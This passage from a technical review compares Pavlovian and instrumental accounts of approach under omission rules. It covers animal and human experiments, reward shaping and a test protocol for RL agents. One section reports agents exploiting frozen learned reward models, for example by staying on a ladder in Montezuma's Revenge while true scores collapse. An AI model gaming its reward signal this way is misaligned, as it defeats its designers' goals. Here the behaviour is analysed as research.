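The two agents also respond differently to a larger task reward. With b = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and µ = 5, the agent whose reward includes the cue approaches on 68% of trials. If the task reward doubles, refraining becomes worth 0.70 and the agent approaches on only 27% of trials. In the Pavlovian agent with ω = 0.8, doubling the task reward slightly raised the rate of approach.

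### Bonuses that cancel out

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed how to reward progress without changing which policy is best. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose the potential is 0.5 at the cue and 0 everywhere else, including at the end of the trial. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, moving to the cue adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Leaving on the next step subtracts 0.5, which is 0.45 when discounted back to the move to the cue, so the two amounts cancel. Staying longer doesn't help, because each extra step at the cue subtracts 0.05. The added rewards have the same discounted total whatever the agent does, so refraining remains the best policy under an omission rule.

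Single steps can still add reward, as the first step toward the cue does here. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that some steps of a loop may add a positive amount, but no policy can raise its total by looping. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with these added rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with different action values. A potential on the cue therefore gives the agent an initial preference for the cue, which it can unlearn.

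In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) compared such potentials with a direct bonus in small grid mazes, where the agent saw only the squares near it. The direct bonus rewarded every step closer to the goal but did not penalize steps away from it. They calculated that an agent could collect a discounted total of about 2 by moving back and forth forever between two neighboring squares, but at most 1 by reaching the goal. In 20 runs with this bonus, no agent learned the task.

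The potentials gave mixed results. One based on the shortest path to the goal sped up learning in a maze where stepping into lava ended the episode. But in another maze, some agents with a small field of view got stuck in loops and never learned, even though looping earned them almost no added reward.

A potential based on straight-line distance more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. The potential had to be zero in states that ended the episode, and it was negative in all others. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore earned an immediate reward of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step toward the goal. Dying gained the agent nothing over the whole episode, but the agent had to learn that. An agent trained with potential-based shaping could likewise approach a cue for some time under an omission rule, even though its best policy is to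 refrain.

### When a learned reward function pays for the cue

A designer can also reward the cue without meaning to. Many agents learn from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two short clips of the agent's behavior people will choose. The standard method assumes that people prefer the clip that contains more reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that people also care about where a clip leaves the agent. For example, someone may prefer a clip in which the agent has earned no reward yet but is about to succeed.

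In their model of these choices, a person judges a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of its final state. The standard method wrongly treats that value as reward, so the reward model learns to reward states that only predict reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in an extreme case, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. This happens with unlimited data when people compare single steps from the same starting state and the comparisons connect all the states.

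Even a little of this confusion can be enough to ruin the agent's behavior. Their main theorem concerns a learned reward that is equivalent to the mixture

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

where β is the degree of "conflation". They apply it to an agent that moves between three states. The first pays nothing, and on each step the agent has only a small probability ε of getting out of it. The second is a stepping stone that pays −1. From there the agent can move on to the goal, which pays a large reward M and sends it back to the first state, or it can stay where it is.

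The best policy is to keep moving. But for any fixed β above zero, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, an agent that maximizes the mixture stays on the stepping stone forever. It earns an average of −1 per step, the worst possible.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, for example, the best policy earns an average reward of 0.97 per step. Reaching the stepping stone takes about a hundred steps, so its value is about 97 higher than the first state's and almost as high as the goal's. The equations imply that with a β of just over 2%, staying at the stepping stone earns more reward than moving on, because the agent can collect the small reward there on every step but can reach the goal only about once in a hundred steps.

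The theorem covers only this example. Marklund and colleagues think their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real reward models, but they expect the general problem to be common. They point to an agent that played Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player must use a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained that agent in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They froze reward models from successful training runs and used them to train new agents. In Montezuma's Revenge and two other games, the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. In the conference version of their paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) add that a video of the agent shows a high predicted reward as it moves up the ladder, which suggests that the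 model rewarded progress toward the key.

Human anticipation may not have caused this, however. In most of the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, a program chose between clips by comparing their game scores. Training with human choices failed in Montezuma's Revenge, so the frozen model probably learned from the program's choices. Ibarz and colleagues suggest instead that the model gets the timing of rewards slightly wrong. The clips lasted about 1.7 seconds, and a choice between two of them doesn't identify which moment earned the points. A reward model could therefore assign reward to a cue because it appears shortly before the points are earned.

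The human choices in the study did cause a related problem. People preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, which produced "reward pits" that trapped agents in repetitive behavior. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents kept exploiting the reward model only when they froze the model. If they kept collecting choices during training, the new choices could correct the model once the agent began to exploit it.

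Confusing value with reward doesn't always favor approach. In autoshaping, food follows the lit key wherever the agent is, so a person comparing clips has no reason to prefer those in which the agent touches the key. The reward model might then give reward whenever the light is on. If a touch turned the light off, as a peck did in the Williamses' experiment, this reward would discourage touching. The ladder is different because the agent has to climb it to reach the key, so it enters the valuable state by approaching.

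### Navigation agents with a Pavlovian reward

Some designers deliberately build cues into the training reward. In *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026) simulated four agents that search a floor plan of 24 by 36 squares for a hidden radio beacon. The positive cues are "gates", openings such as doors where the signal changes from blocked to direct. The negative cues are areas without GPS, where the agents lose track of their own position. Entering a gate adds 5 to the reward, and entering an area without GPS subtracts 5. Being out of the beacon's line of sight subtracts another 2.

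The later version by Shan and colleagues raises the two main amounts to 8 and drops the line-of-sight penalty. The agent receives a reward of 100 for finding the beacon, and the discount factor is 0.98.

Cues affect these agents in two ways. First, the cue reward is part of the total reward, which trains both the action values q of an ordinary Q-learner and a separate state value V. Second, the agent uses V to bias its choices. It adds the size of V to the score of any action that would take it through a gate from an area with a blocked signal, and subtracts the same amount from the score of any action that would take it into an area without GPS. In the equation of Dayan and colleagues, the cue changes only the choice, not the reward.

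In 60 simulated runs, Guidi and colleagues found that agents with the Pavlovian component became competent much earlier than purely instrumental ones, and varied less between runs. Shan and colleagues' full system, which also includes a planner, settled on an efficient policy after about 200 episodes, sooner than any of the simpler versions. Their description implies that the purely instrumental agents received the cue rewards too. If so, the advantage of the Pavlovian agents came from the bias in their choices.

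Neither team tested an omission rule, but the published rewards indicate what effect it would have. Suppose that entering a gate cancelled the 100 points, and that agents could earn them without using a gate. Shan and colleagues' trained agents took 31 steps to complete the task, and 100 points discounted over 31 steps are worth 53. Entering a gate once earns 8 points, so an agent that maximized total reward would stay out. It would enter only if the 100 points were more than 125 steps away.

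Repeated entries would change the answer. The published formula gives a reward of 8 whenever an agent enters a gate from an area with a blocked signal, with no limit on entries. An agent that stepped out and back in every two steps would make up for the 53 points in eight entries. If it continued forever, it would collect 8/(1 − 0.98²) ≈ 202, ignoring the smaller rewards and penalties in the simulation.

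That is more than the full 100 points, so shuttling would increase an agent's reward even without an omission rule. But the trained agents went straight to the beacon. The code may limit the bonus in a way not included in the formula, the agents may never have discovered shuttling, or their teammates may have ended the episode by finding the beacon first.

The choice bias could produce some approach even if each trial allowed only one entry. Refraining would have an action value of 53 and entering a value of 8. V would lie between them and rise as the agent refrained more often. Once the agent refrained on more than about 82% of trials, V would exceed 45, and adding it to the 8 for entering would give a total above the 53 for refraining. With little random choice, the agent would therefore settle at entering on about 18% of trials, a balance of the same kind as in the equation of Dayan and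 colleagues.

This result requires both the bias and the 8 points. An agent with no bias would refrain because 53 is more than 8. Without the 8 points, V could never exceed the value of refraining, so the bias would have almost no lasting effect.

### Recording what the learner receives

Schwartz had to run an experiment to find out whether the darkening of the key was a hidden reward for his pigeons. With an artificial agent, the experimenter can record the task reward and every other reward the learner receives. The record should list bonuses, penalties and the output of any reward model separately. It should also include any rescaling, since some training software adjusts rewards before the agent learns from them, as it did for Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents.

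With this record and the agent's discount factor, the experimenter can calculate which policy earns the most training reward. If that policy is to approach the cue, a return maximizer would keep approaching it too, so persistent approach provides no evidence of a Pavlovian channel. For example, a navigation agent that shuttled in and out of a gate would be maximizing its total reward, but one that entered once on 18% of trials would not, because it would lose 45 points each time even after counting the bonus.

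For a frozen agent, the record has to cover the original training, because the agent may still be pursuing a bonus that its designer removed before the test.

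## What animals and people do when approach cancels reward

The rival explanations all try to explain why the Williamses' pigeons kept pecking, but experimenters have disagreed for decades about how persistent such pecking is. Some pigeons have pecked through thousands of omission trials, while others have almost stopped within 27 sessions. How persistent the pecking seems depends partly on what the experimenter compares it with and partly on which movements count as approach.

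### Comparisons with other schedules

A pigeon that pecks on 40% of omission trials may be insensitive to the loss of grain, or it may be pecking far less than it would if pecks had no effect. To test this, Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *The Role of the Response-Reinforcer Contingency in Negative Automaintenance*, gave eight pigeons two kinds of trial. When the key was red, a peck cancelled the grain. When it was white, pecks had no effect, and grain came as often as it had on red trials, so the two colors predicted grain equally well.

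All eight birds pecked much more at the white key. They also preferred it on occasional trials when both colors appeared together, and their pecking shifted when the experimenters swapped the colors. So the birds were sensitive to the effects of their pecks, but not enough to stop pecking.

Dayan and colleagues' equation produces this pattern if both controllers influence the choice. With µ = 5 and ω = 0.6, the agent approaches on 43% of omission trials. On the matched free-reward trials, approaching doesn't cancel the reward, so only the reward predicted by the cue affects the choice, and the rate rises to 85%. An agent with ω = 1 would approach both cues on 76% of trials. The experiment therefore rules out the possibility that the pigeons respond only to what the light predicts.

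Schwartz and Williams's experiment is also a harder test for feature values than the Williamses' experiment with two keys. In the two-key experiment, food followed the harmless key more often, and that difference was enough to attract the simulated birds of Lesaint and colleagues to it. Schwartz and Williams removed most of the difference, so a learner that tracks only how often food follows each light would have little basis for preferring white.

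The pecking may also persist only because it is slow to fade, even though food after the light no longer sustains it. An extinction procedure, in which the light comes on but food never follows, can test this. Woodard and colleagues (1974), in *Autoshaping*, compared pigeons' pecking when pecks produced grain, when pecks cancelled it, and when no grain came at all. The birds pecked most when pecks produced grain, but they kept pecking even when pecks cancelled it.

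The results for rats are less clear. Stiers and Silberberg (1974), in *Lever-contact responses in rats*, found that rats kept touching a lever that signalled food even when touching it cancelled the food, though they touched it less and in a different way. But Chang and Smith (2016), in *An omission procedure reorganizes the microstructure of sign-tracking while preserving incentive salience*, describe a 1976 experiment by Locurto and colleagues with a different result. Rats moved to an omission schedule touched the lever about as often as rats that no longer got food or that got the lever and food at random times. This suggests that the pairing of lever and food did little to keep the rats touching the lever, and Locurto's group concluded that omission training did not maintain the response.

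### Hidden rewards for pecking

In the early 1970s, Herrnstein and Loveland, and later Hursh and colleagues, argued that conditioned or accidental reinforcement might sustain the pecking. Schwartz's experiment was evidence against one version of this idea, in which the key going dark was the reward. It didn't test whether grain rewarded the bird for walking up to the key.

Wessells built a full explanation on that possibility. A feeding pigeon looks at its food, walks to it and pecks it. Because all three movements normally have the same target, he argued, rewarding one strengthens the others. He watched several pigeons under an omission rule close to the Williamses' and saw them approach the key on nearly every trial. If a bird approached without pecking, it got grain, which strengthened the approach and, with it, the peck. When it next pecked, it got no grain, and both movements weakened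 until it held back again. The cycle could go on indefinitely, even though grain never followed a peck.

To test the link between approaching and pecking, Wessells put a clear plastic wall in front of the key. Three pigeons saw the key light up green before grain arrived and white when no grain followed. They learned to go as close to the green key as the wall allowed and mostly stopped approaching the white one, but they pecked at neither. He then removed the wall and trained them to approach and peck a key that showed a white line. In the final phase, whenever a bird approached the line, the key immediately changed to either the green or the white light. All three birds pecked the green key the first time it appeared, and turned away from the white one.

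Wessells concluded that a history of rewarded approach produces pecking, but the experiment doesn't rule out that birds peck whatever predicts food. Green had also predicted grain, and white had predicted its absence, so the birds would have behaved the same way under either explanation.

His experiment in which approach itself cancelled the grain is more informative, because it removed the hidden reward. Both birds stopped approaching. They still looked at the key, but when it lit up they walked to the other side of the chamber and paced there with their heads held high. As they approached less, grain followed the light more often. According to the equation of Dayan and colleagues, this should have made the cue more attractive, yet the birds didn't start approaching again. A pigeon with a small ω might behave like this, but the result gives no sign of a strong pull toward the cue.

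Unlike Wessells, Peden, Browne and Hearst found that birds kept approaching a food signal even when approaching it cancelled the food (*Persistent Approaches to a Signal for Food Despite Food Omission for Approaching*, 1977). This conflict matters more to the case for a Pavlovian channel than the rate of pecking does. If birds keep approaching when every approach cancels the food, they can't be doing it because approaching earns them food. Wessells had only two birds, and he suggested that their success in not approaching may have depended on their pacing, which kept them busy elsewhere.

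### When pecking nearly stops

Sanabria and colleagues argued that the omission rule reduces pecking too. Their twelve pigeons first received either a short period of autoshaping (14 to 16 sessions), a very long one (168 to 237 sessions), or 4 to 10 sessions of instrumental training. They then spent 17 to 27 sessions under the omission rule. In every condition the pecking almost disappeared, falling to an average of 1.3 pecks per minute. If that rate covers only the time when the key was lit, the pigeons pecked about once every eight trials of six seconds.

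The long autoshaping is a problem for explanations based on habit. A bird that had pecked a lit key for 200 sessions should have had a much stronger habit than one that had pecked it for 15, but the omission rule nearly eliminated pecking in both.

The result is consistent with some of what the Williamses found. All of these pigeons had earlier training in which pecking either earned grain or didn't affect its delivery. The experiment shows that the rule can suppress an established response, but not whether untrained birds would start pecking under it, as the Williamses' ten did. A few birds could also have kept pecking without this being visible in the average.

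One difference in procedure may have contributed. Lesaint and colleagues note that Sanabria's group, unlike the Williamses, kept the key lit for a fixed time whether or not the bird pecked, and gave food only if the bird had not touched the key in that time. A bird could peck several times on one trial and lose only one meal, which makes pecks per minute hard to compare with the percentage of trials with a peck. But the fixed light can't be the whole explanation, because two of the pigeons Schwartz tested kept pecking under a similar arrangement.

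The birds may have differed, as the simulations of Lesaint and colleagues assume. But three years before the 2006 study, its co-author Peter Killeen reported in *Complex Dynamic Processes in Sign Tracking with an Omission Contingency* that his pigeons kept pecking for thousands of trials even though each peck cancelled a feeding. How likely they were to peck changed with the interval between trials. The timing of trials is therefore another possible cause of the disagreement, which isn't simply between two groups of researchers with different birds.

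Killeen also looked at the order of the trials. The strongest pattern was perseveration, meaning that a bird tended to keep doing what it had been doing, whether pecking or holding back. His predictions improved further when he also modeled each trial as strengthening or weakening the association between light and food.

Killeen's birds tended to repeat themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the equation of Dayan and colleagues. It implies that an agent should alternate more than chance would predict. For example, an agent with µ = 5, ω = 0.6 and a learning rate of 0.2 settles at approaching on 43% of trials. Three approaches in a row then lower the value of the cue from 0.57 to 0.29, and the agent's chance of approaching again falls to 25%. Three rewarded trials without an approach instead raise the value from 0.57 to 0.78, and the chance of approach rises to 58%.

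A habit that grows with repetition, regardless of its consequences, would produce runs of both kinds, but it would not explain why a bird began to peck or why the association with food improved Killeen's predictions. Explaining his data therefore seems to require at least two influences, whether food has recently followed the light and what the bird itself has recently done. Because a few long runs can determine the average, a thousand trials from one bird also contain much less information than a thousand independent choices.

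It is reasonable to conclude from omission studies that Pavlovian learning alone can start a bird pecking. Lewon and Domjan write that, given the many such studies, Pavlovian learning without operant learning is "now well-established". Woodruff and Starr's force-fed chicks strengthen the case because they also directed feeding movements at a signal under an omission rule. However, the pigeon data conflict on whether the Pavlovian influence is strong enough to keep an experienced bird pecking.

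### Which movements count

A key or lever records contact, but animals can make contact in several ways. Schwartz and Williams, in *Two Different Kinds of Key Peck in the Pigeon*, measured how long each peck lasted. Under the omission rule, nearly all pecks were shorter than 20 milliseconds. When pecks earned grain after a certain time or number of pecks, they generally lasted two to five times as long. A bird's first pecks were short under every procedure. Selective reward changed how often birds made long pecks, but not how often they made short ones.

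A pigeon may therefore have two responses that an ordinary key counts as one. Peck duration can help test the habit explanation, since pecks left over from a period when pecking earned grain should mostly be long. A key that failed to register the briefest pecks would also make omission training look more effective than it was.

The same problem is worse with rats and levers. Chang and Smith trained ten rats for 12 sessions with two levers. One lever slid into the chamber for ten seconds, followed by sugar solution in a cup. The other signalled nothing. Five of the rats then had 12 sessions in which pressing the first lever cancelled the sugar. Each of the other five was a yoked control that received sugar on the same schedule as its partner in the first group, whatever it did.

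In the first four sessions the two groups pressed at similar rates, but after that the omission rats pressed less. For a sample of trials, the researchers also scored video of the rats at two-second intervals. The table compares the omission phase with the last day of free reward.

| Behavior toward the lever | Omission rats | Yoked controls |
|---|---|---|
| Lever presses | down 71% | down 22% |
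| Biting and grasping | down 87% | down 47% |
| All scored behavior directed at the lever | down 41% | down 40% |

Videos suggest that the omission rule changed what the rats did at the lever, although the lever presses alone suggest that it greatly reduced their interest. Biting fell from 77% of their lever-directed behavior to 17%, while sniffing rose from 0% to 27% and turning toward the lever from 5% to 25%. The rats didn't switch to the food cup, where they spent only about 12% of the time while the lever was out. Total lever-directed behavior fell just as much in the controls, so the omission rule probably didn't cause that decline. It may have happened because both groups now received less sugar than in training.

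With five rats in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups. A more basic limitation, as Chang and Smith point out, is that approaching the lever without pressing it didn't cancel the reward, so they don't know how sensitive approach would have been to losing it. They interpret the sniffing as a sign that the lever kept its incentive salience, meaning its power to attract an animal that wants the reward it predicts.

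Another possible explanation for the sniffing is that the sugar rewarded it, since a rat that sniffed the lever without pressing it got sugar a few seconds later. Grain could have rewarded the approaches of Wessells's pigeons in the same way. The sniffing also does not show that the rats failed to maximize return, because under this rule a rat can stand beside the lever for ten seconds and lose only the time it takes to reach the cup.

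Townsend and Smith (2025), in *Behavioral microanalyses refine sign-tracking characterization and uncover different response dynamics during omission*, repeated the video analysis with more animals and a different comparison. They trained 40 rats for 12 sessions with a lever that signalled a food pellet. For the next five sessions, 20 rats lost the pellet if they pressed the lever, and the other 20 got no pellets at all. Lever presses fell so similarly in both that press counts alone could not distinguish the groups.

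The videos showed that under extinction, the rats stopped paying attention to the lever and by the last session spent almost all of the cue period on something unrelated, such as grooming. Under omission, most rats still directed at least 80% of their scored behavior at the lever, but they bit and grabbed it less and sniffed, watched or lightly touched it more. Townsend and Smith note that others, including Eldridge and Pear in a 1987 study, had also seen animals change how they approached under an omission rule.

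The comparison with extinction shows that the rats' interest in the lever depended on continued food, but not how. Food could have sustained that interest by maintaining the lever's value, by rewarding sniffing, or both, and extinction removes both influences together. The 80% figure also needs care because it includes staring at the lever from anywhere in the chamber. Wessells's birds kept looking at the key even after they had completely stopped approaching it, so a measure that counts looking as approach may find persistence in nearly any animal that still uses the cue to predict food.

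Pressing also did not show how intensely a rat engaged with the lever. A press registered only if the rat applied 25 grams of force. Before the omission phase, rats that bit the lever more did not reliably press it more, and some that spent nearly all their time on it hardly pressed it at all. During omission, the intensity of a rat's behavior was unrelated to the number of pellets it lost. Two rats equally attracted to the lever could therefore lose very different amounts of food because one bit more gently.

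How quickly rats change the form of their approach also depends on the chemical messenger acetylcholine in the nucleus accumbens core, a brain region involved in motivation. Townsend, Amaya and colleagues (2023), in *Nucleus accumbens core acetylcholine receptors modulate the balance of flexible and inflexible...*, infused drugs into this region before each of the first five omission sessions. A drug that blocked one type of acetylcholine receptor made rats keep their old way of responding for longer, while a drug that blocked another type made them change sooner. Once rats had learned the omission rule, the first drug instead shifted their behavior from the lever toward the food. A rat that keeps pressing may therefore be slow to find a way to approach that doesn't cancel the reward, rather than more strongly attracted to the lever.

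### Eye movements in people

Adults in a laboratory rarely walk up to a signal and touch it. *Implementations of sign- and goal-tracking behavior in humans* (Heck, Durieux and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this may be partly because people have learned not to touch what isn't theirs. Most researchers have instead measured attention, especially where people look. Looking is well suited to omission schedules because an experimenter can make a single glance cancel the reward, so no form of the response leaves the reward intact.

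In the usual task, a visual search, people earn a reward by quickly moving their eyes to a target shape. The color of another shape, the distractor, signals whether the reward is high or low. *Don't let it distract you* describes a version by Failing and colleagues in which the experimenters told people to ignore the distractor and warned them that looking at it would cancel the reward, even if they then reached the target in time. People still looked at the high-reward distractor more often than at the low-reward one. The effect was clearest in the eye movements they started soonest.

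People looked at the high-reward distractor more often than the low-reward one. A person who simply maximized reward would have done the opposite, if anything, because looking at the high-reward distractor forfeits more. Comparing the two distractors also controls for random errors and a general tendency to look at the wrong shape.

In Dayan and colleagues' equation, a larger reward increases approach only if the weight ω is above 2/3, and such an agent approaches on more than half of the trials. If people look at the distractor on half of the trials or fewer, a single fixed weight won't fit their behavior. The weight might instead be high for the fastest eye movements and drop as slower control takes over, which would also explain why those movements show the effect most clearly.

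In earlier tasks of this kind, the distractor was the only colored shape on the screen, so it might have attracted attention merely by standing out. Failing and colleagues colored all the shapes to rule this out, and *Selection history*, a 2017 review, takes the result as support for an involuntary bias toward signals of reward. But *Testing reward-cue attentional salience* objects that telling people to ignore something can make them notice it, as when someone tries not to think of a white bear. The instructions might therefore have created part of the attraction, at least once people had learned which color meant the larger reward.

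The experiment in *Learning to avoid looking* (2020) comes closest to Schwartz and Williams's comparison of red and white keys. Looking at the distractor cancelled the reward for one group but had no effect on it for the other. Both groups looked more at the distractor that signalled high reward, but the difference was smaller in the group that lost rewards by looking. Like the pigeons, people learned something from the loss but did not completely overcome the attraction.

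Past rewards can also attract people to a stimulus that no longer signals them. Camara, Manohar and Husain (2013), in *Past rewards capture spatial attention and action choices*, tracked people's eyes while distractors appeared at various places. People glanced more often at distractors in places where they had previously been rewarded, even though looking at them now brought a punishment. Those whose eyes were most easily caught were also more likely to choose those places when given a free choice. This suggests that fast glances and deliberate choices share some source of value, which is hard to reconcile with two fully separate controllers.

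It isn't clear that a glance and a peck have the same cause. An eye movement takes a fraction of a second and usually has no penalty outside the laboratory, so people have little practice suppressing it. In a review, Heck, Durieux and colleagues found 48 studies of human behavior that resembled sign-tracking or goal-tracking, but the studies differed widely in their methods and their definitions of sign-tracking. They concluded that both kinds of behavior exist in people, but that researchers still need better-validated tasks.

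The findings in a later review, *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* by Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026), complicate every omission experiment. Rats respond more strongly to a cue that is only sometimes followed by food than to one that is always followed by food, and the stronger response can outlast the uncertainty. People also pay more attention to cues with uncertain rewards, even when this makes them perform worse. The models of Dayan and colleagues and of Lesaint and colleagues imply the reverse, because they give a less reliable cue a lower value.

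An omission schedule creates this kind of uncertainty when the subject approaches on only some trials. A pigeon that pecks on 47% of trials sees grain follow the light on only 53%. If pigeons, like rats, are more attracted to unreliable cues, the bird's pecking could make the light more attractive than it was when grain always came. Yoked controls see equally unreliable cues, so this effect might help explain why the pigeons of Schwartz and Williams pecked the white key so much, but it can't explain why they pecked the red one less.

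## How to run the test so that rival explanations separate

An experimenter can copy an artificial agent, record every reward it receives and switch off parts of it, none of which is possible with a pigeon. Testing such an agent could therefore settle questions that the animal experiments left open, mainly whether the agent contains a Pavlovian-like channel. Persistent approach under an omission rule isn't enough to show this, because it can also result from habit, a hidden bonus, random choice, confusion about the rule or a lack of learning.

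### The task and its phases

The task needs only a short corridor. The agent starts each trial in the middle, and a colored object, the cue, lights up at a randomly chosen end. The cue stays lit for ten steps whatever the agent does. The agent then receives a reward of 1, wherever it is standing. Under the omission rule, however, entering the cue's half of the corridor cancels the reward.

This arrangement avoids several problems in the animal experiments. Rats could sniff a lever without pressing it and still get their sugar, but here any form of approach cancels the reward. The cue doesn't go dark after an approach, so darkness can't act as a hidden reward. Entering the empty half of the corridor has no effect, so entries there give a baseline for aimless movement.

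The agent also doesn't have to fetch the reward, so it can't save time by moving early. Otherwise, approach that only saves time could look Pavlovian. In the simulations of *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, agents learned to go to the food tray when a stimulus signalled food, because being there early let them eat sooner. In the corridor, those agents would gain nothing by moving, and moving is penalized more than staying in that model, so they should stay where they are.

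Training begins with free reward and continues until approach levels off, for example until the average across agents has changed by less than two percentage points over three successive blocks of 1,000 trials. The experimenter then copies each network and puts the copies into different conditions, so the groups match more exactly than groups of animals ever do. In one of the drug experiments by Townsend and colleagues, lever pressing rose at different rates in the two groups of rats before either received a drug, so the researchers had to measure later changes against each rat's average over its last three training sessions.

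The agents keep learning in the omission phase until approach levels off again. A simple Q-learner needed about 300 trials to cut its approach rate to 1% after free reward, and a large network may need far more. The experimenter should also check that each agent has both approached and refrained many times.

A second set of agents should start under the omission rule, as ten of the Williamses' pigeons did. Reward never follows approach for these agents, so they can't have a habit or goal left over from rewarded approach. Dayan and colleagues' equation predicts that they will end up approaching at the same rate as agents that first had free reward.

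Each condition needs many training runs, each started from a different random seed. The agent is the independent unit, because all of its trials share one training history. If approach rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, estimating the average to within 5 points takes about 60 agents. Published simulations are often smaller. Lesaint and colleagues simulated eight sign-trackers and eight goal-trackers, and Brown and Young trained 298 agents but gave each a different training history.

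The spread across seeds also helps separate the explanations. A Pavlovian weight of 0.8 should bring every agent to about the same intermediate rate of approach. If half the agents always approach and the other half never do, the average may look the same, but accidents of early training are a better explanation.

### What each control rules out

The yoked agent is a copy that sees the same cues and receives the same rewards as its partner, which is under the omission rule, regardless of what the copy does. The cue therefore predicts reward equally well for both agents, and any difference in their behavior shows how much the consequences of approaching the cue affect what they do.

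A neutral cue tests whether the agent is drawn to any object that lights up. Townsend and colleagues used a second lever that appeared as often as the first, also for ten seconds, but was never followed by food. The lever that signalled food varied between rats, and no more than two trials of the same kind came in a row.

Varying the roles of the objects is just as important for neural networks. Crosses influenced Brown and Young's agents most and the color black least, and training on one feature sometimes changed the value of another. If the cue were always a cross and the neutral object always a black ring, a preference for the cue might reflect only how the network processes images.

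During the omission phase, a neutral cue is a poor standard of comparison because approaching it loses the agent no reward, so even a return maximizer may approach it half the time. It is better to compare the two cues in yoked agents, for whom approaching either one has no consequences.

A second, harmless cue in a side branch added to the corridor lights up at the same time as the first, and approaching it doesn't affect the reward. This control tests whether an agent that keeps approaching the original cue can at least redirect its approach to the harmless one, as the Williamses' pigeons did. A return maximizer should avoid the original cue but be indifferent between approaching the harmless one and avoiding both. A feature-value learner should prefer the harmless cue, as in the simulations of Lesaint and colleagues.

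Under the reversed rule, the agent gets the reward only if it enters the cue's half of the corridor. This tests whether the agent can learn from consequences at all. A Q-learner with a choice steepness µ of 5 makes the wrong choice on 0.7% of trials under either rule. With a Pavlovian weight ω of 0.8, it errs on 62% of omission trials but only 0.7% of reversed trials, because the pull toward the cue helps under the reversed rule. An agent that does badly under both rules probably learns poorly. Staying put requires no movement, so a network that can learn to walk to the cue for a reward but can't learn to stay put has a problem specific to the cue.

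Another group of agents sees a signal that shows which rule is in force. These agents also see their own last action and last reward, as the networks of Moskovitz and colleagues did. If approach disappears with these extra observations, the agent was probably confused about its situation. The experimenter should mix omission trials with reversed trials to confirm that the agent can use the signal, since an agent that ignores it may still be confused.

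### Excess approach over the yoked agent

The main measure compares each agent with its yoked copy:

excess approach = approach rate under omission − approach rate of the yoked agent

Zero excess means that the consequences of approaching make no difference. Butcher, Brenneis and colleagues (2022), in *Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making*, describe "Pavlovian control", in which an agent learns to predict an event and makes a fixed response whenever the prediction exceeds a threshold. Such an agent should show zero excess. Suppose the response is approach and the threshold is 0.3. Under omission, approach lowers the prediction and refraining raises it, so the agent would approach on roughly 70% of trials. Its yoked copy would see the same cues and rewards, so it would form the same predictions and make the same choice on every trial.

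Most agents should have a negative excess, because losing rewards gives them a reason to approach less. The table shows what Dayan and colleagues' equation implies at µ = 5. Each figure is rounded separately.

| ω | Approach under omission | Approach by yoked agent | Excess, in percentage points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 50% | −49 | −5 |
| 0.2 | 4.5% | 72% | −68 | −4 |
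| 0.4 | 20% | 83% | −63 | −3 |
| 0.6 | 43% | 85% | −42 | −2 |
| 0.8 | 62% | 82% | −19 | −1 |
| 1 | 76% | 76% | 0 | 0 |

The excess in percentage points doesn't rise steadily with ω. A weak Pavlovian channel makes the excess more negative, because the channel has a large effect on the yoked agent and only a small one on the agent that loses rewards. An agent with ω of about 0.54 has the same excess as a return maximizer.

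The last column avoids this problem. The log-odds of approach are the logarithm of the ratio of the approach rate to the rate of refraining. If the cue has value v, the log-odds are µωv − µ(1 − ω) under omission and µωv for the yoked agent. Subtracting the second from the first leaves −µ(1 − ω), the contribution of the instrumental controller alone. Dividing the yoked agent's log-odds by v gives µω.

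For example, suppose an agent approaches on 62% of omission trials and its yoked copy on 82%. Their log-odds of approach are about 0.5 and 1.5, and the difference gives µ(1 − ω) ≈ 1. Reward follows the cue on 38% of trials, so dividing the yoked copy's log-odds by 0.38 gives µω ≈ 4. Adding the two results gives µ ≈ 5, so ω ≈ 0.8.

A deep network may not follow this equation, so researchers should report both approach rates along with any estimate of ω. The yoked agent's rate is the more sensitive sign of a weak channel. At ω = 0.2, an agent would approach on 72% of trials under the yoked schedule but on fewer than 5% under omission. A cue bonus or an old habit could also raise the yoked agent's rate, so researchers still need the other controls to interpret it.

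### Removing random choice

Gradually reducing random choice (raising µ) separates a return maximizer from an agent with a strong Pavlovian channel, because the maximizer's approach rate falls while the other agent's rises. The maximizer approaches on 0.7% of omission trials at µ = 5 and on less than 0.01% at µ = 10, and its rate continues toward zero. The agent with a strong Pavlovian channel (ω = 0.8) approaches on 62% of trials at µ = 5, 66% at µ = 10 and 70% at µ = 20, and its rate tends to 75%. An increase is clear evidence that random error is not the cause of approach, but the lack of one is less informative, because approach also falls to zero in an agent with ω below 1/2.

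The agent has to keep learning as its choices become less random. Freezing the trained network and making it always take its preferred action would be easier, but can give the wrong answer. At µ = 5, the cue is worth about 0.57 to an agent with ω = 0.6, and the total strength of refraining is slightly higher than that of approaching. If this agent were frozen at that point and its choices were no longer random, it would never approach, just like a maximizer. If it kept learning, the rewards it gained would make the cue more attractive, and it would settle at approaching on 33% of trials. An agent with ω = 0.8 would approach on every trial if frozen, but on 75% if it kept learning.

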